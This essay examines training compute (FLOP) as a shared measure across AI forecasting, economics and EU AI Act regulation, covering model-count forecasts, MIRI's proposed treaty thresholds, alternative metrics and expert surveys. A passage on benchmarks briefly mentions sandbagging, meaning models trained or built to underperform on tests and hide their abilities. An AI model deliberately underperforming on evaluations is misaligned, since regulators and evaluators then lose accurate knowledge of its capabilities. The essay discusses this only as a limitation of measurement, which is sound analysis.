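| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Under a fixed threshold, the workload grows faster every year. Going by the medians, 22 models cross 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. Raising the threshold tenfold, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would delay this growth for the EU by only roughly two years, since there would be about as many models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028 as above 10^25 at the end of 2026.

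A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would cover about 15 new models a year throughout. Kumar and Manning suggest that regulators may like this stability, but much of it follows from their assumptions. Suppose the largest run takes a share s of all training compute, and the models in the top band are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Their average size is then about 0.39 times that of the largest, so their number is roughly

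0.9/(0.39 × s) ≈ 2.3/s

With a share of 16%, in the middle of Kumar and Manning's range, the formula gives about 15 models. The formula no longer includes total compute, so the number stays constant as long as the largest developer's share does. In Epoch's data the number was less steady, at 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% ranges. They call this considerable evidence, but they had fitted it to data from the same years. Their result for 2024 is a better test because they left that year's data out of the fit. Their median estimate was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had supplied the size of the year's largest model as an input.

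Forecasts based on the same data source could still differ. For dates between August 2025 and August 2026, the predictions of Erben and colleagues ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

The number of models above a threshold also differs from the number a regulator must supervise. Some developers release models only outside the EU, and some image and video generators may not be general-purpose. But a company that modifies someone else's model may take on duties. Epoch's database leaves out less prominent models, so the medians are probably somewhat low.

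A lawyer reading the AI Act sees a fixed compute threshold. This kind of forecast suggests that the workload it creates could more than triple in three years, and Erben and colleagues relied on similar reasoning when they advised the EU to raise the threshold. The Commission has not raised it, so the forecasts have changed the advice but not the law. The effect was larger within forecasting, where Epoch's measurements of compute and algorithms moved the date in Davidson's model to 2030.

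### A treaty threshold below today's models

MIRI, whose founder rejected Cotra's method, has proposed an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be built safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Developers could keep using existing models and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP.

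The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the reasoning behind these numbers, much of which comes from other fields. MIRI adapted its case for counting FLOP from Erben and colleagues. It also used the estimate in Ho's 2024 study that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. MIRI expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into force. By then, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. DeepSeek-R1, which MIRI describes as near the frontier, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

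MIRI also concluded from forecasts that the danger might be close. It cites OpenAI's plan to develop an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and warnings from AI companies that their models might help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

However, MIRI set the 10^24 limit as a precaution, well below the compute used for current frontier models, and did not derive it from a forecast. According to MIRI, nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and the situation is like driving through fog towards a cliff. Scaling laws predict loss, not dangerous abilities, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

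This precaution is large by Cotra's figures. She gave the most weight to the medium-horizon network anchor, which had a median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods. Six years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year would reduce that to about 4 × 10^31, still about 40 million times MIRI's limit. MIRI is guarding against the possibility that the true requirement is far below such estimates. Someone who accepted every measurement behind the treaty could still want a much higher limit because they were willing to take more risk.

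The shared count lets engineers check the treaty's details. MIRI wants to monitor clusters equivalent to at least 16 H100 chips, and it calculates that a cluster at this threshold would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. This assumes that the chips always run at their peak 16-bit speed. At 40% utilisation, about what Meta achieved with Llama, they would need five years, or two and a half if the developer switched to 8-bit numbers. MIRI's margin against small secret clusters is therefore probably wider than it claims, and anyone can work this out by putting the engineers' figures into its calculation.

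### Parameters, cost and benchmark scores

Cotra had a practical reason to choose compute. Epoch AI points out that compute is easy to measure, whereas "data" and "algorithms" have no standard units. But several other quantities also have units, so a fair test has to compare FLOP with them.

| Quantity | Known before training? | Comparable between models? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
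| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Fairly well, if the counting rules match | Partly, from chip, energy or cloud records |
| Number of parameters | Yes | Poorly between different designs | Yes for open models, with difficulty for closed ones |
| Training cost | Yes, as a budget | Poorly, because prices and accounting differ | Partly, from company accounts |
| Benchmark scores | No, only as a forecast | Well, if the tests and conditions match | Yes after release, unless the model hides its abilities |

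Parameter counts are the closest alternative to training compute in convenience. Heim and Koessler rate the two equally for ease of measurement and external verification, but rate parameter counts lower for their link to risk and for how hard they are to manipulate. A developer can remove parameters from a finished model without making it much less capable, and a mixture-of-experts design can add many parameters with little benefit. Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but performed worse. Parameter counts also do not reflect the amount of training data, while training compute does so at least partly.

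Training cost would suit economists well, because firms make decisions in money. It would work less well in law, because estimates of it differ. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, less than half of what Llama's chip-hours imply. Companies could also disagree about whether to include salaries and failed experiments. Because a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much compute each year, a fixed dollar threshold would correspond to a larger training run each year.

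Benchmark scores are closer to what people want to know about a model, but they aren't available before training, so they can't be used to decide who must notify a regulator by then. The phrasing of a question can change a score, and a developer can train a model to do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Heim and Koessler also note that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability, since the testers may have failed to bring it out.

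Outsiders can check compute in several ways. A regulator could compare an estimate based on chip-hours with one based on parameters and data, or work out the chip-hours from the electricity used. Cloud companies also keep billing records. But Erben and colleagues admit that the first two checks can be off by a factor of two and would not expose a company that consistently falsified its figures. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which limits the EU's access to cloud records.

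The comparison is convincing for rules that apply before training and for forecasts that start from scaling laws. The ratings are a "first-pass" judgement by two advocates of compute thresholds, though the weaknesses they describe in the alternatives are real. Economists could have used money about as well as FLOP in much of their analysis. Benchmark scores are better for ranking finished models, as the example of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 shows.

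### FLOP as a standard unit

A sceptic could say that any standard unit does what FLOP does here. A chemist and a customs officer both use kilograms, but that doesn't mean they reason together about chemistry.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a common notation proves cooperation. It applies to President Biden's 2023 order, which used the unit without giving any calculation that connected 10^26 operations to risk. It is less convincing about the forecasts of the number of models, because Kumar and Manning needed estimates for particular models that engineers, forecasters and lawyers would all recognise, and a unit alone does not supply those. The fields shared something closer to a list of models with a figure beside each one.

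FLOP counts are also less standardised than kilograms, because an engineer and the EU can count the same training run differently. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because scaling laws describe only that stage, while the AI Act also includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. Anyone who uses a figure from another field therefore has to know how it was calculated.

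### One research network

A more serious objection is that much of the exchange took place among people who already worked together. Three of the four people who wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre had ties to Epoch. Jaime Sevilla directs Epoch, Lennart Heim co-wrote its report on hardware trends, and Alexander Erben co-wrote an article for it on hardware failures. The study takes its estimate of falling compute prices from that report, and its estimate of how little failures slowed Llama's training from that article.

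Kumar wrote his forecast as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heim had worked when he and Koessler argued for compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning thank Heim and several Epoch researchers for comments. Cotra and Sevilla commented on Epoch's summary of Cotra's report, and both Cotra and Davidson did their forecasting for Open Philanthropy.

When studies share authors, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers. If Epoch's estimate of a model's training compute is wrong, the error can reappear in a forecast, an economic model and a policy study, and readers may take the three as confirming one another. Shared authorship does not make the results wrong, though, and someone who has studied both chips and regulation may be better at spotting when a number could mislead.

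The count was also useful to people outside the network that promoted it, who often used it to disagree. Hooker used it to argue against compute thresholds. The Commission counted private synthetic data, although its outside experts preferred to leave it out. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports compute as an imperfect proxy because companies will have to track it anyway to calculate their energy use, but asks for an alternative based on capabilities. The network still produced most of the studies that carried results from one field to another.

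### What developers still disclose

Epoch's database depends on what developers reveal or outsiders can infer, and public training-compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026 are hard to find. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg charts the largest estimate to date in the database for each month up to August 2026. He does not name the models, and the line stays level when no new record appears, so the chart cannot show whether any closed model from 2026 has an estimate. He also warns that figures for undisclosed models are uncertain and may change.

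Epoch AI now publishes more about companies and chips. The ten latest entries in its *Data Insights* on 18 November 2026 covered topics such as chip shipments, computing capacity and benchmark results, and none gave the training compute of an individual model. In September it began estimating how much compute five leading developers use, but even these totals are hard to establish. Epoch's Josh You wrote in another analysis that he had no great estimate for each of the five and started from the power capacity that OpenAI had disclosed for its data centres. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai revealed their research spending in documents for their stock-market listings in January 2026, but spending figures do not give a FLOP count.

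Capability scores are easier to get because anyone with access to a model can test it. Epoch's index, for example, gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a range of 159 to 166. Regulators could infer a model's training compute from such results, which Erben and colleagues suggest as a way to catch undeclared runs. But this would be a poor way to fill the database, because researchers could not then use the inferred figures as independent evidence of how performance depends on compute.

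This objection is the strongest of the three for anyone who wants to keep using the count this way. Kumar and Manning predicted a median of 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, but if developers keep their figures private, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the prediction was right. The EU's rules may help the Commission, since companies must report their estimates to it. But unless the Commission publishes those estimates, company engineers and regulators would share the count, and forecasters and economists would have to guess.

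### Star's three components

The list of models fits Star's requirement of a common object better than the unit of compute does. For models up to about 2025, people in several fields could look up the same training run and find roughly the same figure. Differences of 10 or 20% in how to count the compute seldom mattered outside the law. It is uncertain whether newer closed models still have a common figure.

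Engineers, forecasters and regulators also each use the training count in a more exact way of their own. This is less true of economists, because they often need total research compute or running costs and use the training count mainly to decide when automation becomes possible.

Star also wanted movement in both directions, and the EU threshold is the clearest case. Lawmakers chose 10^25 FLOP, which influenced what researchers measured. Epoch then kept a count of the models above the threshold, and Kumar and Manning checked their forecast against that count. Erben and colleagues used Epoch's data to advise the Commission on whether to move the threshold. Growth economics has had less influence in return. Davidson and Epoch adopted training requirements from forecasters, but economic data have not shown whether 10^36 FLOP is the right amount.

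## The case that the shared count hid disagreement

People can look up the same training run, agree on its FLOP count and still misunderstand one another about what it means. The argument that sharing the count encouraged such misunderstandings also has four premises:

1. The fields use training compute to estimate different things.
2. Those targets can come apart, so one can change while another stays the same.
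3. People have drawn conclusions about one target from evidence about another.
4. Sharing a number made these mistakes harder to notice.

Earlier cases show that the targets differ and can change independently. GPT-5, for example, was better than GPT-4.5 but probably used a quarter of the training compute. Whether this misled anyone depends on what people wrote about the number. It could have misled them because one word had two meanings, an assumption behind the number was out of date, or a value judgement looked like a measurement.

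### One word with two meanings

The simplest confusion is between an amount of computation and a speed. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, an online guide to the EU rules on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gave the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models as 10^23 "floating point operations per second". Reaching that speed would take about 250 million H100 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. A later copy of the overview leaves out "per second". The German trade publication Digital Magazin reports that this confusion is surprisingly common, even in official documents. The confusion probably does little harm, because no company comes near such a speed and anyone can look up the right unit.

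Confusing compute with capability is harder to correct. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists two conditions under which a model has systemic risk. It calls one the "compute threshold condition", but describes it as having capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the Act, capability is the condition and compute is only evidence for it. A company can therefore cross the compute threshold and still rebut the presumption that its model meets the condition, which would make no sense if the two were the same.

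"Systemic risk" also has more than one meaning. According to a question-and-answer document from the European Commission, a model may pose systemic risk because it is very capable or because it affects the EU market significantly for other reasons. Training compute partly indicates how capable a model is, but the number of users may matter more for the model's effect on the market.

The exception to the rule has a similar ambiguity. The ground for it, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, is that a model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks". But the Commission wants companies to argue from the model's capabilities and does not accept safety measures as a reason. A company whose model is very capable but has strong safety measures could wrongly believe that it qualifies.

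Forecasters and economists have had similar trouble with "effective compute" and "horizon". "Effective compute" has two meanings, and Alexander seems to have used "horizon" in two senses when he argued about Cotra's anchors. The confusion over "horizon" is the clearest error of this kind in a forecast, but the FLOP count did not cause it.

### Assumptions from an earlier year

Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on older image-recognition models, and it has held up poorly. Anyone who repeated her median date of 2050 also relied on that rate. The assumption was easy to find in her report, and Hobbhahn questioned it within two years, but people who saw only the date had no way of noticing it.

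The EU threshold combines a fixed number with a standard that changes over time. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge points out that lawmakers chose the Act's broad phrase "the most advanced models" because they expected its meaning to change.

The industry submission *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* shows how a shared compute count can cause confusion. It asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 risked covering "a broader range of less capable models than the regulation originally intended". That is true only if "less capable" means less capable than the best models of the day. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 had more than four times the effective compute of GPT-4, so a model trained well with that much compute would probably have been better than the models lawmakers had in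 mind when they agreed on the Act.

The Act's test for capabilities is based on rank, which partly supports the submission. But a reader who cares about what a model can do might wrongly conclude that the models crossing the threshold are getting weaker.

Neither example shows that an unstated date deceived anyone. Legal commentators have mostly pointed out the problem. Pinsent Masons notes that the Commission has a duty to update the threshold when necessary, and reports that the arrival of DeepSeek had already prompted discussion of it. Digital Magazin writes that FLOP as a criterion has a recognisable expiry date.

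The Commission has changed a threshold quickly when it could do so alone. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the draft guidelines with the final ones of July 2025. The draft suggested 10^22 FLOP as a sign that a model was general-purpose, and within months the Commission raised this figure tenfold. That figure is in non-binding guidelines, whereas the 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself.

### Value judgements that look like measurements

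A developer can measure how many FLOP a training run takes, but a regulator can't set a threshold from that measurement alone, because the choice also depends on how much risk people will accept. Suppose 100 models exceed 10^25 FLOP and five of them are dangerous. Of the 20 that also exceed 10^26 FLOP, four are dangerous. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would free 79 harmless models from extra duties, but it would also exempt one dangerous model.

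Some accounts of the EU rules give the impression that the compute threshold alone determines whether a model is dangerous. A tax and legal bulletin by the consultancy EY (2025) gives the threshold and adds that "this level of computation could significantly affect public safety". This wording presents the computation itself as the hazard, whereas the Act is concerned with the effects that models might have.

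Privacy-Web's *Hoe worden AI-modellen voor algemene doeleinden gereguleerd* explains that models above 10^25 FLOP are considered to pose systemic risks because models trained with more compute tend to be more powerful. This tendency is a reason to expect those models to be capable, but showing that they are too risky to leave without extra rules requires a further argument.

The Star's news report *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) says the Commission defines models with systemic risk by their "very advanced computing capabilities". A reader could easily take this phrase to mean the computers, but the legal definition, quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, refers to what the model can do.

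Digital Magazin accuses the Commission of presenting a political decision about which AI abilities matter to society as a technical measure. It also warns that FLOP alone are weak evidence of a model's abilities or risks. Yet the article says that the Act classes models at or above the threshold as potentially highly dangerous, which is a stronger claim than a presumption about capability.

These examples are good evidence that people have drawn conclusions the FLOP count does not support. They are weaker evidence of harm, because all of them are short explanations for general readers or clients, and none led to a documented mistake by a developer or regulator.

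### What the experts disagreed about

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how specialists think about the number. The researchers asked experts about 98 statements in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to a network of AI experts run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and 111 were AI researchers from outside the network. 166 people took part and 116 finished.

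Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The averages for compute varied a great deal with what the statement proposed:

| Statement about training compute | Average |
|---|---|
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| There should be at least two tiers of compute thresholds | 0.24 |
| Some thresholds should be defined in terms of compute | 0.28 |
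| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Companies that exceed one should do additional risk assessments | 0.97 |
| Since compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, it should not be used on its own to decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |

Respondents supported having some compute thresholds much less than they supported thresholds based on capabilities (1.13) or risk estimates (1.07). Their answers also varied most on compute thresholds, but the standard deviation of 0.97 was only slightly above the 0.958 for the next most disputed statement, on whether capability thresholds should decide when to pause development. If respondents had spread their answers evenly over the five options, the standard deviation would have been 1.41.

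The survey cannot fully explain why respondents disagreed. One person might reject compute thresholds because they think FLOP predict capability badly. Another might accept the prediction but want the threshold to target harm from widespread use instead. A third might accept both the prediction and the target but think the extra safety is not worth the cost to companies. All three would give the same answer, because every survey statement about compute is about what people *should* do.

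Agreement was higher when a statement named a specific use for the threshold, such as finding models that need a closer look. This suggests that part of the disagreement was about what the threshold was for. However, fewer people answered the later questions, so the averages do not come from exactly the same group.

Respondents from private companies slightly opposed using compute to find models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else supported it (0.79). An obvious explanation is that the two groups disagree about how much extra work is acceptable, since companies would have to do it. But private-sector respondents were also less inclined to agree that the limitations of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set, which is closer to a question of fact. Only about 25 of those who finished the survey worked in the private sector, so the difference may not hold for companies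 in general.

A separate public consultation let its 45 participants give reasons. Nineteen said compute was useful because it stands in for a model's capabilities before anyone can test them. Twenty-five objected that it was an imperfect proxy for risk. These views are compatible because the first is about capabilities and the second is about risk. One participant valued compute thresholds for a third purpose, focusing on developers with large resources and sparing small ones.

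Another participant thought that "a single, clear, and objective metric" made compute thresholds a strong tool against threats to public safety. Even if the count is objective, deciding how much danger justifies regulation requires a value judgement. The participant had been asked whether the thresholds were appropriate, so this answer comes closer than the legal bulletins to a case of a value judgement hidden by a measurement.

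A future survey could help separate the sources of disagreement by asking respondents how likely a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP is to have a particular dangerous ability, which harms the threshold should prevent, and how many harmless models they would accept regulating to find one dangerous one.

### Three positions that partly overlap

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, uses compute thresholds as an example of a question on which scientists have no consensus. He cites Heim and Koessler's paper among those in favour of well-designed thresholds and Hooker's as the case for avoiding them. He also cites several papers, including some of his own, for the position that compute may work when combined with measures more closely tied to risk.

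These positions are closer than they look. Heim and Koessler already combine two measures, since they want regulators to use compute only as a first filter and then examine capabilities. Hooker would accept compute as part of an index if the threshold moved with the models released each year. Sorting researchers by whether they are for or against the metric hides that they disagree partly about what should happen after a model crosses the threshold.

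Bommasani also assumes that thresholds have a single purpose, which he describes as finding a measurable stand-in for the riskiest models. That purpose suits a law meant to prevent harm, but lawmakers have other aims too, such as identifying frontier models. Researchers could agree completely on how well compute predicts risk and still disagree about which of these aims a law should have.

Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. IPCC scientists try to reach agreement through discussion instead of voting, and can describe alternative interpretations when they fail. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that this process favours expected, quantified outcomes and plays down extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus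 on compute might cover the scaling of loss thoroughly but include little about the dangers that made lawmakers interested in compute.

### Whether the warnings worked

Defenders of the shared count can reply that nobody hid its limits. Heim and Koessler acknowledged them, and the Commission's AI Office described compute as an "imperfect proxy" when it consulted companies. On this view, a common number exposed disagreements. Hooker could criticise the same thresholds that Heim and Koessler defended, and companies could propose 10^26 FLOP in place of 10^25. If lawmakers had written only about "powerful models", these people might have taken much longer to discover their disagreement. Yudkowsky also rejected Cotra's comparison with the brain despite the shared unit.

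This is a good defence of the specialists. Several of their readers also kept the warning. Orrick describes the draft threshold as a proxy for generality and capability, and Paul, Weiss presents the 10^25 rule as a presumption alongside the legal definition. Lawyers who advise developers need to know that a client might be able to challenge its classification. The wording in EY's bulletin and The Star's report suggests that the warning is more easily left out in writing for a wider audience, though these are too few examples to show how often that happens.

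Even readers who repeated the warning could use it selectively. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* welcomes the phrase "imperfect proxy" because a compute threshold may cover too many models and may miss large improvements that need little compute. Its proposals would deal only with the first problem, because a company below the higher threshold would have little reason to take an optional capability test that might bring it extra duties.

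The warning that compute is an imperfect proxy is also ambiguous. In the Commission's consultation, compute was an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, while in the survey it was an imperfect proxy for risk. People can agree that the proxy is imperfect while thinking of different targets, and without agreeing on how imperfect it is.

It is less certain that a shared number makes such mistakes harder to notice. If the EU had chosen a training cost of $16 million, journalists might just as easily have treated expensive models as dangerous. Training compute could still make matters worse, because the precision of its unit may give people confidence in the whole claim. They can look up and correct a wrong unit, as artificialintelligenceact.eu eventually did, but they have no comparable way to check whether 10^25 FLOP is dangerous.

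### The same range with a different meaning

Climate science has an older example of a number whose meaning changed while its value stayed much the same. Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in average global temperature if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'* traces the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C to a 1979 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. The IPCC was still giving that range in 2013 (Wagner and Zeckhauser, 2018, *Deep and persistent climate uncertainty*).

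In 1998, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues studied climate sensitivity as a boundary object. Lahn summarises their findings in *Boundary Objects*. Climate modellers first used the concept to compare their models, and early assessments used the range to summarise the models' results. In 1995, the IPCC's chair presented it to governments at the first UN climate conference, in Berlin. Policymakers came to treat climate sensitivity as a measurable property of the real climate, and their interest led scientists to try to estimate it as one.

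By 2013 the IPCC called the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C "likely", which in its vocabulary means a probability of at least 66%. That is a different claim from saying that a set of models gives results in that range, because the true value could be outside it if all the models shared the same error. Someone who had followed only the two numbers would not have noticed the change.

The meaning of the 10^25 FLOP figure has changed in a similar way. It began as a rough guide to the size of the most advanced models in 2023, became legal evidence of high-impact capabilities, and in some accounts came to mean a dangerous level of computation. Such a change can also be productive. Policymakers' interest gave climate scientists a new question, much as the EU threshold led Epoch to count the models above it.

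Hiding disagreement may do harm, though. Van der Sluijs et al. (2010) later argued that the IPCC's search for consensus gave too little attention to scientific and political dissent. They thought this had helped to politicise climate science and, in the Netherlands, had held back a full political debate. Nobody has shown that compute thresholds have had such an effect.

The comparison fails in an important respect, because scientists can learn more about climate sensitivity. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist, told Carbon Brief that an unchanged range did not mean unchanged uncertainty. *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) then narrowed the 66% range to 2.6–3.9°C. No experiment could correct the 10^25 FLOP threshold in this way, because it is a choice rather than an estimate. Researchers could, however, estimate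 how likely models trained with that much compute are to have a given ability, and lawmakers could publish the result beside the threshold.

Climate scientists are also better able to convert one meaning into another. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, explains that climate sensitivity has several definitions. One is based on 150 years of warming after carbon dioxide quadruples, and in climate models it usually gives a slightly lower value than the full long-term response. Engineers and regulators have no reliable way to convert FLOP into risk. Policymakers can at least see from a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C that scientists are unsure, which they cannot see from a single threshold.

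Global warming potential, another measure in Lahn's chapter, is a better example of a value judgement that looks like a measurement. It converts other greenhouse gases into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. A tonne of methane counts as about 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years but only about 30 over a century, so the result depends heavily on the period chosen. The IPCC's scientists offered three periods for discussion. Policymakers soon treated the measure as a fact about the climate and used it to calculate emission limits and the price of carbon credits.

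Values can affect estimates of climate sensitivity too. *How do value-judgements enter model-based assessments of climate sensitivity?* (Undorf, Pulkkinen and colleagues, 2022) starts from the argument that scientists' choices can depend on how bad they think a particular mistake would be. A scientific estimate and a legal threshold therefore differ partly in degree.

Lahn also describes what can happen when people notice the values behind a number. In 2007, the IPCC published a box with the emission cuts that developed countries as a group would have to make to limit warming to 2°C. Negotiators in Bali used it as a common basis for discussing how to share the effort. The scientists who produced the box later published figures for developing countries too. Critics called these unfair, and the "Bali Box" lost its authority.

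The Commission could face a similar dispute if it revises the EU threshold. It would have to decide whether to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow or lower it as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. People who accepted 10^25 FLOP did so for different reasons, and either choice would favour some of those reasons over others.
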